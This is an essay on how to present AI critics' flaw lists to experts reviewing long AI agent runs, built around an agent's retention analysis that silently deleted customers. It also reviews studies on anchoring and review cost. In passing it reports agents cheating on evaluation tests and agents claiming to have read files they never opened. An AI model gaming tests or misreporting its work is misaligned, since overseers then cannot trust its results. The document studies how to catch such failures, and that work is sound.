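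Finally, an expert reviewing long work probably needs at least a short statement of why the evidence might matter. A reader can see that a quotation contradicts a sentence, but the command at step 212 looks harmless on its own. The statement could be a question, such as "Did these customers close their accounts?" None of these experiments tested flags in that form.

### Tools that link findings to the record

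Some tools for reviewing agent runs already attach evidence to each finding. One is Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute built with the software developer Meridian Labs. Its users write scanners, which are prompts or programs that search runs for a particular pattern. According to Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, each result shows the model's explanation with links to the messages it cites. A flag on the retention run could link to step 212 in the same way.

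Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend that scanners cite the relevant part of the record, for instance by line number. They report that scanners sometimes flag something that is clearly not there, and that requiring a citation makes this less common and makes checking easier. They also recommend asking the scanner for its explanation before its grade. Their advice comes from using these tools, and they don't give figures for how much each practice helps. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes using such tools to find agents cheating on its tests.

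Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, can examine a collection of runs. Transluce's *Docent Agent* explains that the tool writes a report citing the runs behind each claim, and that users can open its reading plan to trace a claim back. However, each stage of the plan can cite only the material it received directly. If one stage turned the retention run into notes and the next wrote flags from those notes, the flags could cite the notes but not step 212. A critic that works in stages should therefore pass the original step numbers and quotations to each later stage.

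In one set of tests, Docent found that agents were trying to use software packages missing from their environment. Transluce reports that adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. This shows that Docent can find faults that matter, but not how much its citations help an expert confirm them.

The studies with users are small. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agent runs with 93% accuracy in a new interface and 80% in an ordinary dashboard, but they were looking up information, not searching for mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface for finding mistakes, and it hardly improved accuracy.

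*From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that experts first help define what would count as success and which milestones matter. AI tools would then produce a narrative of the run, its key decision points, and evidence linked to the source. The abstract leaves open how valid these signals are and where helping a reviewer ends and automated judgment begins.

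### A one-page review packet

The neutral summary and the flaw list can go into a single packet that an expert reads before opening the record. For the retention run, it might look like this:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Description | The shop asked whether weekly emails keep more customers than monthly ones. The agent joined the order and account tables, deleted 3,000 of the 20,000 customers and compared the rest. It reported retention of 54% for weekly emails and 50% for monthly ones, an 8% rise. |
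| Requirement met | Count only orders within 90 days. Step 301 filters the orders by date. |
| Requirement not met | Include every customer in the trial. The data has 20,000 customers at step 118 and 17,000 at step 301. |
| Flag: step 212 | The command deletes every customer with an empty account-status field. Its output shows 1,000 deletions from the monthly group and 2,000 from the weekly group. The database guide states that closing an account empties this field. With these customers included, retention is 45% for monthly emails and 43.2% for weekly ones. Should customers who closed their accounts count as lost? |
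| Flag: step 118 | The join could count customers with two accounts twice. Step 97 merges duplicate accounts. Did the join use the merged table? |
| Minor flags | Step 31 has a spelling mistake, step 290 repeats a calculation and step 365 has an unlabelled axis. |
| Unverified claim: step 400 | The report states that the shop assigned customers to the two groups at random. No step confirms this. The shop would have to. |
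| Not examined | The critic did not check the significance test at step 330. It had no access to the mailing records, so it could not confirm that customers received the emails. |

The description gives the number of deleted customers instead of using the word "cleaned". The flag on step 212 has no verdict or confidence score, but it isn't entirely neutral because the recalculated figures make the consequence obvious. A program can reproduce those figures, which makes them easier to check than a statement that the step is probably wrong.

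The requirements should come from the expert or the person who set the task. If the critic wrote them from the agent's plan, they might be "join the tables", "calculate retention" and "test for significance", and the run would appear to meet them all. Xu and colleagues saw a similar failure when an AI split questions about deception into smaller tasks. Those tasks covered the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but never whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

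A program should use the critic's log to list what the critic did not examine. A list written by the critic would be less reliable, because agents often claim to have read files they never opened. The log has limits too, since a critic can open the significance test and still miss that it counts orders instead of customers. But an expert who sees step 330 on the list at least knows that the critic did not check it.

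Some parts of this packet have experimental support, while others are a matter of judgment:

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Quotations and exact locations for each flag | Evidence, mostly from beginners and law students working with sentences, articles and court files |
| No verdict or confidence score | Evidence from crowd workers checking single sentences that the AI was unsure about. Applying it to experts and long work is a judgment |
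| A list of requirements | Limited evidence. Both groups of law students had a checklist, so the experiment did not measure its effect |
| A short neutral description | Judgment that the reader needs some orientation. Summaries alone did not help the law students in Nielsen and colleagues' experiment |
| Flags phrased as questions, with recalculated results | Judgment |
| Separate sections for unverified claims and unexamined material | Judgment, supported by evidence that agents overstate what they have read |
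| A limit of one page | Judgment. A run with many serious flags should get a longer packet |

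## Choosing when, and to whom, the flaw list is shown

An expert who starts with the one-page packet learns about the deletion at step 212 within a minute or two, but may then look less carefully at whatever the packet leaves out. This anchoring can also lead the expert to adopt the critic's assessment of the flagged steps. Showing the list later, or to fewer experts, should reduce both problems, but it also delays the help or withholds it from some experts.

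### A mediocre list and a perfect one

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of how a flaw list changes a reviewer's search. They planted 48 quality issues in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines and had 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience, review the programs. About seven in ten of the issues, such as duplicated code, made the programs harder to maintain. The rest were errors in what the programs did.

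The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions:

- **No aid.** Developers wrote the review from scratch.
- **ChatGPT review.** Developers started from comments that GPT-4 had written in response to a one-sentence request. These comments covered 42% of the planted issues on average.
- **Perfect list.** Developers started from a list of every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote it, had ChatGPT rephrase it and presented it as AI-written.

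Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own.

| | No aid | ChatGPT review | Perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Issues reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Reported issues that came from the supplied comments | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
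| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

With the ChatGPT review, developers reported more issues but did not find more of the planted ones. The extra issues were mostly minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the planted issues 2.2 on average and ChatGPT's additional ones 1.6. ChatGPT also missed some serious bugs, including one where a program used base 8 instead of base 16 to produce hexadecimal numbers.

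Neither list saved time, and the differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. Even developers with the perfect list had to read each comment and check it against the code.

Developers with the ChatGPT review could have done much better. If they had kept the 42% of planted issues that ChatGPT found and then found half of the remaining 58%, as unaided developers would have on average, they would have reached about 71%. They may have fallen short because they searched less. The issues ChatGPT missed may also have been the hardest for people to find.

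Two other results point to anchoring. Developers with the ChatGPT review added about 4.7 issues of their own, while unaided developers reported 7.7. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because nobody can add an issue that is already on the list. Developers with the review also commented on fewer different lines as a group, although individual reviews covered about as many lines in every condition. The list therefore mainly led different developers to the same places, rather than narrowing each review.

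The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. The published regression implies that the ChatGPT review could have halved or nearly doubled a developer's odds of finding a planted issue (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.98). A developer who would find half the issues unaided could therefore find anywhere from 33% to 66% of them with the review.

There is also some evidence against anchoring. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers saw an existing comment about one bug. The researchers expected the reviewers to overlook other kinds of bug, but the reviewers did not. A reviewer may, however, have more reason to keep looking after seeing one comment than after seeing a list of nine.

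### Why critiques helped in other experiments

Critiques did help in both OpenAI experiments. Labellers found more hidden flaws, and contractors wrote more comprehensive reviews of code.

The most convincing explanation is that Tufano and colleagues used a weaker critic. CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than unaided contractors did, whereas the ChatGPT reviews covered fewer planted issues than developers found alone. A list that covers fewer issues than its reader would find alone is useful only if it includes some the reader would miss. Developers accepted good flags when given the perfect list, which supports this explanation. That result can't show whether they would have searched for anything else, because the list left no planted issues to find.

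The reviewers and the task may also have mattered. The developers found half of the planted issues unaided, while OpenAI's labellers found only 27% of the hidden flaws, so the labellers had more room to improve. A developer can read a 528-line program in full, so pointing to a line saves little effort. It would save much more in a run of 400 steps.

The choice of measure explains less. A count of all reported issues would have made the ChatGPT review look successful, with 11.8 issues instead of 7.7. But the labellers also found more of the specific flaws hidden for them, and that measure is close to the one Tufano and colleagues used. Neither measure separates decisive mistakes from the rest, and most of the planted code issues would probably not change a verdict.

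The critic is now very old. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 code changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. Between February and July 2026, the share of bugs that the best model named in its top five comments rose from 47.7% to 71.9%. The paper still cites Tufano and colleagues for the effect on human reviewers, and no replication of their study with a current critic appears to have been published.

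If a current critic covered 72% of the planted issues, a developer who confirmed its correct flags and added nothing would find 72%, well above the 50% found without help. Anchoring would then do less harm on average. It could still do serious harm where the critic is weak. The AI reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested, for example, did up to 25.5 percentage points worse on a large company's own code. Reviewers who have learned to trust a strong critic might search even less for the mistakes it misses.

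### Showing the list before reading

The main reason to show the list first is that experts often can't read long work without it. Reading all 400 steps of the retention run would take nearly seven hours, so an expert who tried to read everything first might never reach the list.

Reviewers also tend to like help at the start. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), ten developers reviewed one code change with an AI summary and suggestions given in advance, and another with an assistant that only answered questions. Most preferred the advance help, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. One worried about being "colored" by the suggestions and missing something else. The researchers collected opinions but did not count the bugs the developers found.

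Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, measured how the timing of an AI's assessment affects experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of a particular disease. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight had to record their own diagnoses first.

The AI gave each finding a confidence score and added a red triangle if the score was at least 60%. Findings just below 60%, which have no triangle, can therefore be compared with findings at or just above it, which have one.

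| Share of findings that radiologists marked as present | AI shown at once | AI shown after own diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| AI confidence 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| AI confidence 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

The jump at the threshold was 28 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's output at once and 15 points for the others. The triangle evidently influenced radiologists beyond the effect of the score itself, and it influenced those who had not yet formed an opinion more.

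This influence helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the findings with the most reliable answers, when the AI was right, radiologists who saw its output at once were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for the others. When the AI was wrong, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 66%. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%.

Anchoring was weaker for findings that needed immediate care, where it would have been most dangerous. When the AI flagged one of these findings, radiologists marked it as present in 67% of cases if they saw the AI's output at once and 65% if they saw it later. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results, but it suggests that experts may think harder for themselves when a mistake would be serious. They must first recognise that it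 would be serious, and a reviewer can't see that about step 212 without asking who the deleted customers were.

A neutral summary can anchor a reader too. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 members of the public read customer reviews of a product and an AI summary of such reviews, in varying order. The summary influenced opinions more when it came first, and participants often underestimated its influence. These summaries were openly positive or negative, so a neutral one should have less effect. But a neutral summary that reports an 8% rise still gives the reader a conclusion before any evidence. An expert who wants to avoid anchoring would have to delay reading that result as well as the flags.

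### Showing the list after an unaided first pass

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before they see an automated review. They did not test this order, but a list shown after the reviewer has searched the whole program can't anchor that search, and it can still add flaws the reviewer missed.

People who have already formed an opinion may ignore good advice. In the X-ray study, radiologists who recorded their own diagnoses first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. That is about 5% of the cases in which they and the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate overall (94% versus 90%). They also rated the AI as less useful.

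Experts don't always hold firmly to their first opinion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that experts given AI help moved, on average, about halfway from their unaided assessments towards the AI's answer, and further under time pressure. An expert who makes a first pass and then rushes through the list might therefore still defer to it too much.

How experts record their first opinion probably matters. The radiologists had answered yes or no for every finding, so the AI could only agree or disagree with them. An expert reviewing an agent run could instead list the problems found so far and the parts not yet read, and leave the verdict open. A flag on step 212 would then be new information rather than a reason to reverse an approval. None of these studies compared the two kinds of notes, so this is a judgment about what is likely to work.

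#### What the first pass costs

Radiologists who diagnosed first spent no more time than the others, about 190 seconds per image in both groups. But a radiologist has to look at the whole image anyway. An unaided pass over a long agent run is mostly extra work, and most experts don't have time for a full one.

Suppose the expert spends 30 minutes reviewing the retention run unaided before opening the flaw list, which doubles the review to an hour. If one run in ten contains a decisive mistake and the unaided review raises the chance of catching it by five percentage points, then over 100 runs it adds 50 hours of work and corrects 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 more verdicts. That is 100 hours per corrected verdict, compared with about 28 hours for the flaw list in the earlier calculation.

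The five points are an assumption, and the true gain could be close to zero for well-hidden mistakes. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper. An unaided pass protects an expert's independent judgment, but this helps little if the expert would find almost nothing alone.

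A short pass can still be reasonable for an important decision. In the shop's case, the expert might read the agent's report, write down what would have to be true for the 8% to be right, and look at a few of the steps that matter most for those conditions. One obvious condition is that the agent counted every customer, so the expert would already have this in mind when they saw the flag on step 212.

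### Showing the list on request

Another option is to hide the list until the expert asks for it. According to Fogliato and colleagues, earlier experiments found that showing AI advice only on request, or after a delay, reduced reliance on the AI and improved performance, but took more time.

Hiding optional material can also save time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes trials at Meta, where an AI model proposed code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers took longer when they saw these proposals, apparently because they felt obliged to check them. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the proposals so that reviewers had to click to open them. Reviewers might feel similarly obliged to check flags. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), the average time to close a code change at one company rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8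 hours 20 minutes after it introduced an AI reviewer, although other things may have changed too.

Experts may not ask for the list when they most need it. The retention report looks complete and its result is plausible, so a manager who doesn't doubt it has no reason to open the list. Showing flags only on request therefore suits the nitpicks at steps 31, 290 and 365 better than the serious flag on step 212. If the tool hides serious flags during a first pass, it should show them automatically before the expert can approve the work.

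Delaying the list may matter less if the flags contain no verdicts. Jain and colleagues found that quoted evidence alone did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong, so a reader who sees evidence first may be less likely to adopt the critic's opinion. But evidence still draws attention to particular steps, and participants in that study never had to search for errors elsewhere.

### Showing the list to one of two reviewers

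When two experts review the same work, one can have the flaw list while the other works without it. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) analyses this choice for scientific journals. An editor can read an AI assessment of a manuscript directly, so human reviewers are useful mainly for what they add to it. If both reviewers see the assessment, they may repeat its mistakes, investigate related questions and miss the same problems. The editor then gets less independent information than two reviews would normally provide.

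If neither reviewer sees the assessment, they stay independent but lose whatever help it would have given them. Gans argues that showing it to only one reviewer can combine the benefits, provided it improves that reviewer's work.

#### A worked example

Suppose the shop asks two analysts to review the retention run, and each has a 50% chance of missing the decisive mistake. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the chance stays at 50%, so the second analyst adds nothing.

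Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If each analyst misses the mistake with probability m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

m² + ρ × m × (1 - m)

With m = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, this is 35%.

A flaw list can lower m while raising ρ. The table below shows how the two effects trade off if an analyst without the list misses mistakes independently of the other analyst. The last column gives the correlation below which both analysts should have the list.

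| Miss rate without list | Miss rate with list | Both miss: neither has list | Both miss: one has list | Both miss: both have list | Share with both if ρ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25–50% | never better |
| 50% | 40% | 25% | 20% | 16–40% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 20% | 25% | 10% | 4–20% | 0.38 |
| 95% | 60% | 90% | 57% | 36–60% | 0.88 |

The top row resembles the result for the ChatGPT review, which left detection at 50% and drew developers to the same lines. Giving both analysts the list from such a critic can only do harm, but sharing it becomes more attractive as the critic improves.

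The bottom row may be more realistic for very long work. When unaided reviewers find almost nothing, as in Queen and colleagues' test with an AI-written paper, little is gained by keeping one of them unaided. Both should then have the list unless their blind spots are nearly identical. Giving the list to only one reviewer therefore makes the most sense when the work is short enough, or the expert good enough, for an unaided review to find serious mistakes.

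#### How alike reviewers' misses are

Even without a shared aid, people's misses are correlated, because some mistakes are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast-cancer screening, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

The data on code changes give a rough measure of this. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs that Yang and colleagues collected and missed the rest. The best AI reviewer missed 20% of the bugs that people had caught and 36% of those that people had missed. So 18% of all the bugs escaped both people and the AI, compared with 14% if their misses had been independent. The correlation is about 0.17, but some of the difference may arise because the researchers collected the two kinds of bug in different ways.

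Separate reviews by a person and the AI would together have caught the other 82%. Nobody tested what happens when the person reads the AI's comments first, and anchoring could lower that figure.

Two people who read the same list probably have more in common than that. In the X-ray study, radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately agreed with each other somewhat more than those who saw it later (a kappa of 0.55 versus 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that existing studies do not show that greater agreement among a few reviewers guarantees a correct judgment.

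More agreement between reviewers is a bad sign if they agree because neither looked beyond the list, but two reviewers will also agree when both check the same evidence and confirm a real flaw.

Giving each analyst a list from a different critic would not fully solve the problem, because different critics miss many of the same things. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that the errors of several human reviewers partly cancel out, while models trained on similar data are likely to share biases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also lists redundancy among three AI reviewers of the same paper as a problem. A person without a list is more likely to notice something different. In the AAAI-26 trial described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, reviewers said the AI reviews overlooked points a person would probably have caught.

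#### Reviewers who get a list anyway

An analyst without the official list might ask a chatbot for one. Kim and colleagues studied a randomised trial at the ICML 2026 conference in which some reviewers were not allowed to use AI and others could use it to understand papers and polish their writing. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using it anyway. Among those with limited permission, 36.5% reported at least one prohibited use. The survey was voluntary, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

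Gans considers the case where reviewers already consult private tools that make similar errors. Sharing an official assessment may then help by replacing some of that use. Giving it to only one reviewer may still work better than giving it to both or neither, depending on whether reviewers follow the rules and how much work checking takes.

Waiting until both reviews are in does not fully protect the reviewers' independence either. Gans notes that reviewers who know which issues the later assessment will cover may change what they investigate. An analyst who expects a critic to check the data handling might concentrate on the statistics and never open step 212. The same could happen when a single expert makes an unaided first pass. It may help to ask reviewers for their own findings on every important part of the work, without telling them what the critic will cover.

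For the retention run, the shop could give one analyst the full packet and the other only the record, the agent's report and the requirements. The second analyst would not see the flags or the 60-word summary, because a shared summary that calls the deletion "cleaning" could mislead both analysts in the same way. They would write down their findings separately before comparing them. If only one analyst is available and the decision is important, that analyst could reasonably do a short first pass before reading the full packet. For routine runs that nobody could otherwise review, the analyst should start with the list.

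## Working through the flagged items

Whether experts see the flaw list at the start or after a first pass, they have to decide what to do about each flag. Three questions cover most cases:

1. Is the flag correct?
2. Would it change the verdict?
3. Does the cited evidence show it?

For the flag on step 212 of the retention run, all three answers are yes. The agent deleted the customers, and counting them reverses the result. The evidence also has to show that these customers had left. The database guide's entry for the field shows this, but the delete command doesn't.

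An important flag can come with poor evidence. If the critic had cited only the delete command, the flag would still be right, and the expert should look up the field before dismissing it. The flag on step 118, by contrast, cites a real join, but that join doesn't show that the agent counted anyone twice.

It is often quickest to ask first whether the flag would matter if it were true. The misspelling at step 31 would not matter, so the expert can skip the other two questions.

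The way to check the evidence depends on the claim. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested their own AI reviewer, Skepthical, and eleven other systems on 357 errors planted in 30 preprints. Skepthical opens the cited paper to check a citation, uses computer algebra to check an equation and runs code to check a number. On astrophysics papers, it caught 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no such lead on machine-learning papers, where the models' own knowledge of the literature seems to be better. Opening the source is therefore most useful in fields where the critic's own knowledge is weak. Most false alarms on unaltered papers were about mathematics, so an expert should redo the calculation before accepting a mathematical flag.

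### Scientists rate 2,960 criticisms

In May 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reported a study that used a similar three-part test. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' peer reviewers and three AI models. The models could read each paper's supplements and code, search the web and raise up to five points.

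The scientists marked a criticism as correct only if they had no doubt about any part of its main point. They then rated the significance of the correct criticisms from 0 to 2, and judged whether those that scored at least 1 had enough evidence. A correct criticism passed the whole test if it scored 2 and had enough evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

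| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models raised more incorrect points than the top-rated human, but their correct points were more significant on average. The correct points from GPT-5.2 and Claude also had better evidence. GPT-5.2's lead on the combined measure is statistically significant (p = 0.009), while the smaller leads of the other two could be due to chance.

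The combined measure is a share, so it doesn't measure how many good criticisms each reviewer made, and the human reviewers could raise as many points as they liked. The top-rated humans received 544 ratings that passed the whole test, and GPT-5.2 received 259 (some criticisms count twice because two scientists rated them). An editor who read only GPT-5.2's reviews would have seen fewer poor criticisms but also fewer good ones. The models' limit of five points may also have raised their scores by making them choose their strongest points.

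No human reviewer had raised about 26% of the AI criticisms. Of these, 82% were correct and 48% passed the whole test, compared with 55% of the criticisms that a human had also raised. An expert therefore shouldn't dismiss a flag just because no other reviewer has raised it.

#### A stricter idea of significance

In this study, a problem was "significant" if fixing it would meaningfully improve the paper, which is a much lower bar than changing the verdict. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) set a higher bar in *PaperCritic*, where a point had to raise a moderate to significant concern that one of the paper's main claims, or the central evidence for it, might not hold. They had GPT-5.4 label 23,215 points from human and AI reviews of machine-learning papers. It rated 55% of the points as sound, and only about half of those met the higher bar. Someone looking for decisive mistakes will probably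 have to set aside many correct flags.

Experts also disagree about what matters. In the *Nature* study, a second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed on correctness in 85.8% of cases and on evidence in 88.0%, but on significance in only 59.9%. They might have agreed more if they had faced a specific decision, such as whether to email every customer once a week, so it makes sense to write down the decision before opening the list.

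### Why flags go wrong

The scientists left 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviews. The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that a model lacked knowledge of the field's conventions. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for leaving out details needed to reproduce its analysis, and a scientist replied that CERN keeps this information internally. Claude Opus 4.5 called some ecological models weak because they explained between 5% and 36% of the variation, but the scientist who rated this criticism considered 36% impressive.

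Experts can often dismiss such flags quickly, but a step can follow convention and still be wrong. If the shop's analysts always delete rows with an empty account-status field, step 212 is wrong even though it follows their usual practice.

In another 46 comments, scientists complained that the demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of brain disorders relied on gene data from healthy people. The scientist agreed with the facts but called the criticism unconstructive because the authors could not realistically fix the problem. That is a fair complaint about advice to authors, but a flaw that nobody can fix may be the best reason to reject a conclusion when the reader needs a verdict.

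In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that a model had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction and gave its equation. According to the researchers, this happens because an agent that has read more than it can hold at once condenses the material and loses details. The false alarm about step 118 is similar, since the critic overlooked the merged accounts at step 97. Before accepting that something is missing, an expert should search the whole record for it.

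#### Dismissing a good flag

Experts can also be too quick to dismiss a flag. The researchers had GPT-5.4 apply the three-part test and compared its ratings with the scientists'. GPT-5.4 rejected 41 of the 743 criticisms that both scientists considered correct, and accepted 13 of the 36 that both considered incorrect.

In most of the wrongful rejections, GPT-5.4 found something in the paper that dealt with part of the criticism and treated the whole criticism as answered. A human expert could do the same with the retention run. Suppose the agent noted at step 215 that no empty fields remained. The expert might take this as an answer to the flag on step 212, although the fields were gone only because the agent had deleted the customers.

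These numbers are also a reason not to let a second model filter the list unsupervised. GPT-5.4 would have removed 23 bad criticisms and 41 good ones, because good criticisms were far more common.

### Newer models and longer lists

The researchers turned 78 of the papers into a benchmark called PeerReview Bench. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's points that another AI model judges to pass the three-part test. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' best points that the AI reviewer also raises.

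| AI reviewer | Most points allowed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6 |
| PaperCritic-4B | not stated | 76.3% | 49.7% | 58.7 |

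Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.4 was more precise than GPT-5.2 but raised fewer of the human reviewers' points. PaperCritic-4B is a small model that Ryu and colleagues trained to find serious, well-founded problems. It reviewed only the main text of each paper, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the others. Stronger general-purpose models have come out since these tests.

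Raising GPT-5.4's limit from 5 points to 15 made a bigger difference than switching between the leading models. Its average list grew from 3.6 points to 7.4, and its precision did not fall. But each extra point added about 4.2 percentage points of recall, compared with about 7.4 for each point on the short list.

More flags don't always mean more mistakes found. In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in 512 comments when it reasoned at length, and 66 in 704 comments when it didn't. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 in 227 comments, or 4.4 comments per error. A reviewer who used GPT-5.5's list of 512 instead would have to check 285 more comments and could find 19 more planted errors, or one for every 15 additional comments. Some comments that don't match a planted error may point to real errors that were already in the papers.

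A stronger critic may not reduce the share of false alarms. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) tested three Claude models on 20 computer-architecture papers. The strongest model raised more of the human reviewers' points but also more false alarms. Precision was between 0.63 and 0.69 for all three.

### What the extra flags cost

Developers can make a critic's list of flaws longer or shorter, for instance with the search method used for CriticGPT. To choose a length, they need to know how much more time reviewers spend for each additional real flaw they catch, which can differ from the average time per flaw.

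Suppose the shop has 100 agent runs to review, 20 of them contain a decisive mistake, and each flag takes three minutes to check.

| | Three flags per run | Eight flags per run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags to check | 300 | 800 | 500 |
| Checking time | 900 min | 2,400 min | 1,500 min |
| Decisive mistakes caught | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Time per mistake caught | 100 min | 200 min | 500 min |

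The shorter list would have caught nine of the twelve mistakes. The extra flags on the longer list take 1,500 minutes and catch only three more, so each additional catch takes 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. The longer list's average of 200 minutes per mistake, twice that of the shorter list, understates this because it includes the first nine catches.

Whether the long list is worth the extra time depends on how much harm a missed mistake does. If that harm equals losing h minutes of work, the short list saves 9h - 900 minutes overall and the long list saves 12h - 2,400. The long list saves more only when h is above 500.

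| Harm from each missed mistake | Net saving with three flags | Net saving with eight flags | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min (someone has to redo a chart) | -360 min | -1,680 min | No flaw list |
| 300 min (an analyst has to redo a report) | 1,800 min | 1,200 min | Three flags |
| 6,000 min (the shop emails every customer weekly) | 53,100 min | 69,600 min | Eight flags |

The shop could vary the length of the list, checking three flags on routine reports and eight on any report that will change how it treats its customers.

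Three minutes per flag may be an underestimate. The scientists in the *Nature* study averaged nine and a half minutes per criticism, although this includes reading the papers and rating some criticisms twice. At nine minutes per flag, each additional catch would take 1,500 minutes. That would still be well worth the time for the email decision, but not for most reports.

### Starting with the flags that matter most

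Checking the most serious flags first can save much of this time. An expert who starts with step 212 can send the retention report back after a few minutes, without opening the other five flags. To approve a report, the expert still has to deal with every flag that could change the verdict. If the agent is going to repair the run, it should also receive the unchecked flags, because any problems they identify might survive the repair.

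Ryu and colleagues used two scales that could help order the flags. One measures how directly a point challenges a main claim, from "unrelated" to "directly challenges". The other measures how badly the point would undermine that claim, from "negligible" to "significant". Experts who used the scales agreed only moderately (average rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.56), so the scales are better for sorting flags into a few groups than for ranking them precisely.

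On these scales, the flags on steps 118, 212 and 400 of the retention run would come first, because all three cast doubt directly on the 8% figure. The expert could ask the shop about random assignment right away, since the answer may take a day, and check steps 212 and 118 while waiting.

### Noticing a mistake without changing the verdict

A confirmed flag is useful only if the expert acts on it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts with teaching experience to score 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects. The experts then saw an AI's score and reasons for each aspect, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and analysed 26 of these planted errors.

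The experts often noticed the planted errors. Their average agreement was 2.73 out of 5 with the planted errors and 3.85 with scores the AI had got right. The AUC was 0.77, which means that a randomly chosen planted error had a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score about 77% of the time. Experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores.

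But the experts seldom changed their own scores. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was right. The 21% is no cause for concern, because leaving a rating alone can be the right response to a wrong AI score.

The 17% is more relevant to flaw lists, because the AI's advice was good in those cases. Almost all of these revisions were improvements, but across the scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell only from 0.87 points to 0.73. Many of their ratings needed no change, so the study can't show how often an expert recognised a good reason to revise and ignored it. Even the improvement is uncertain, because a researcher set the reference scores after seeing the AI's comments, and no group scored the videos twice without AI help.

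Still, the result fits the earlier X-ray study, in which radiologists rarely changed a diagnosis they had already recorded. An expert reviewing the retention run might likewise agree that the agent deleted 3,000 customers, call this a limitation and approve the report anyway.

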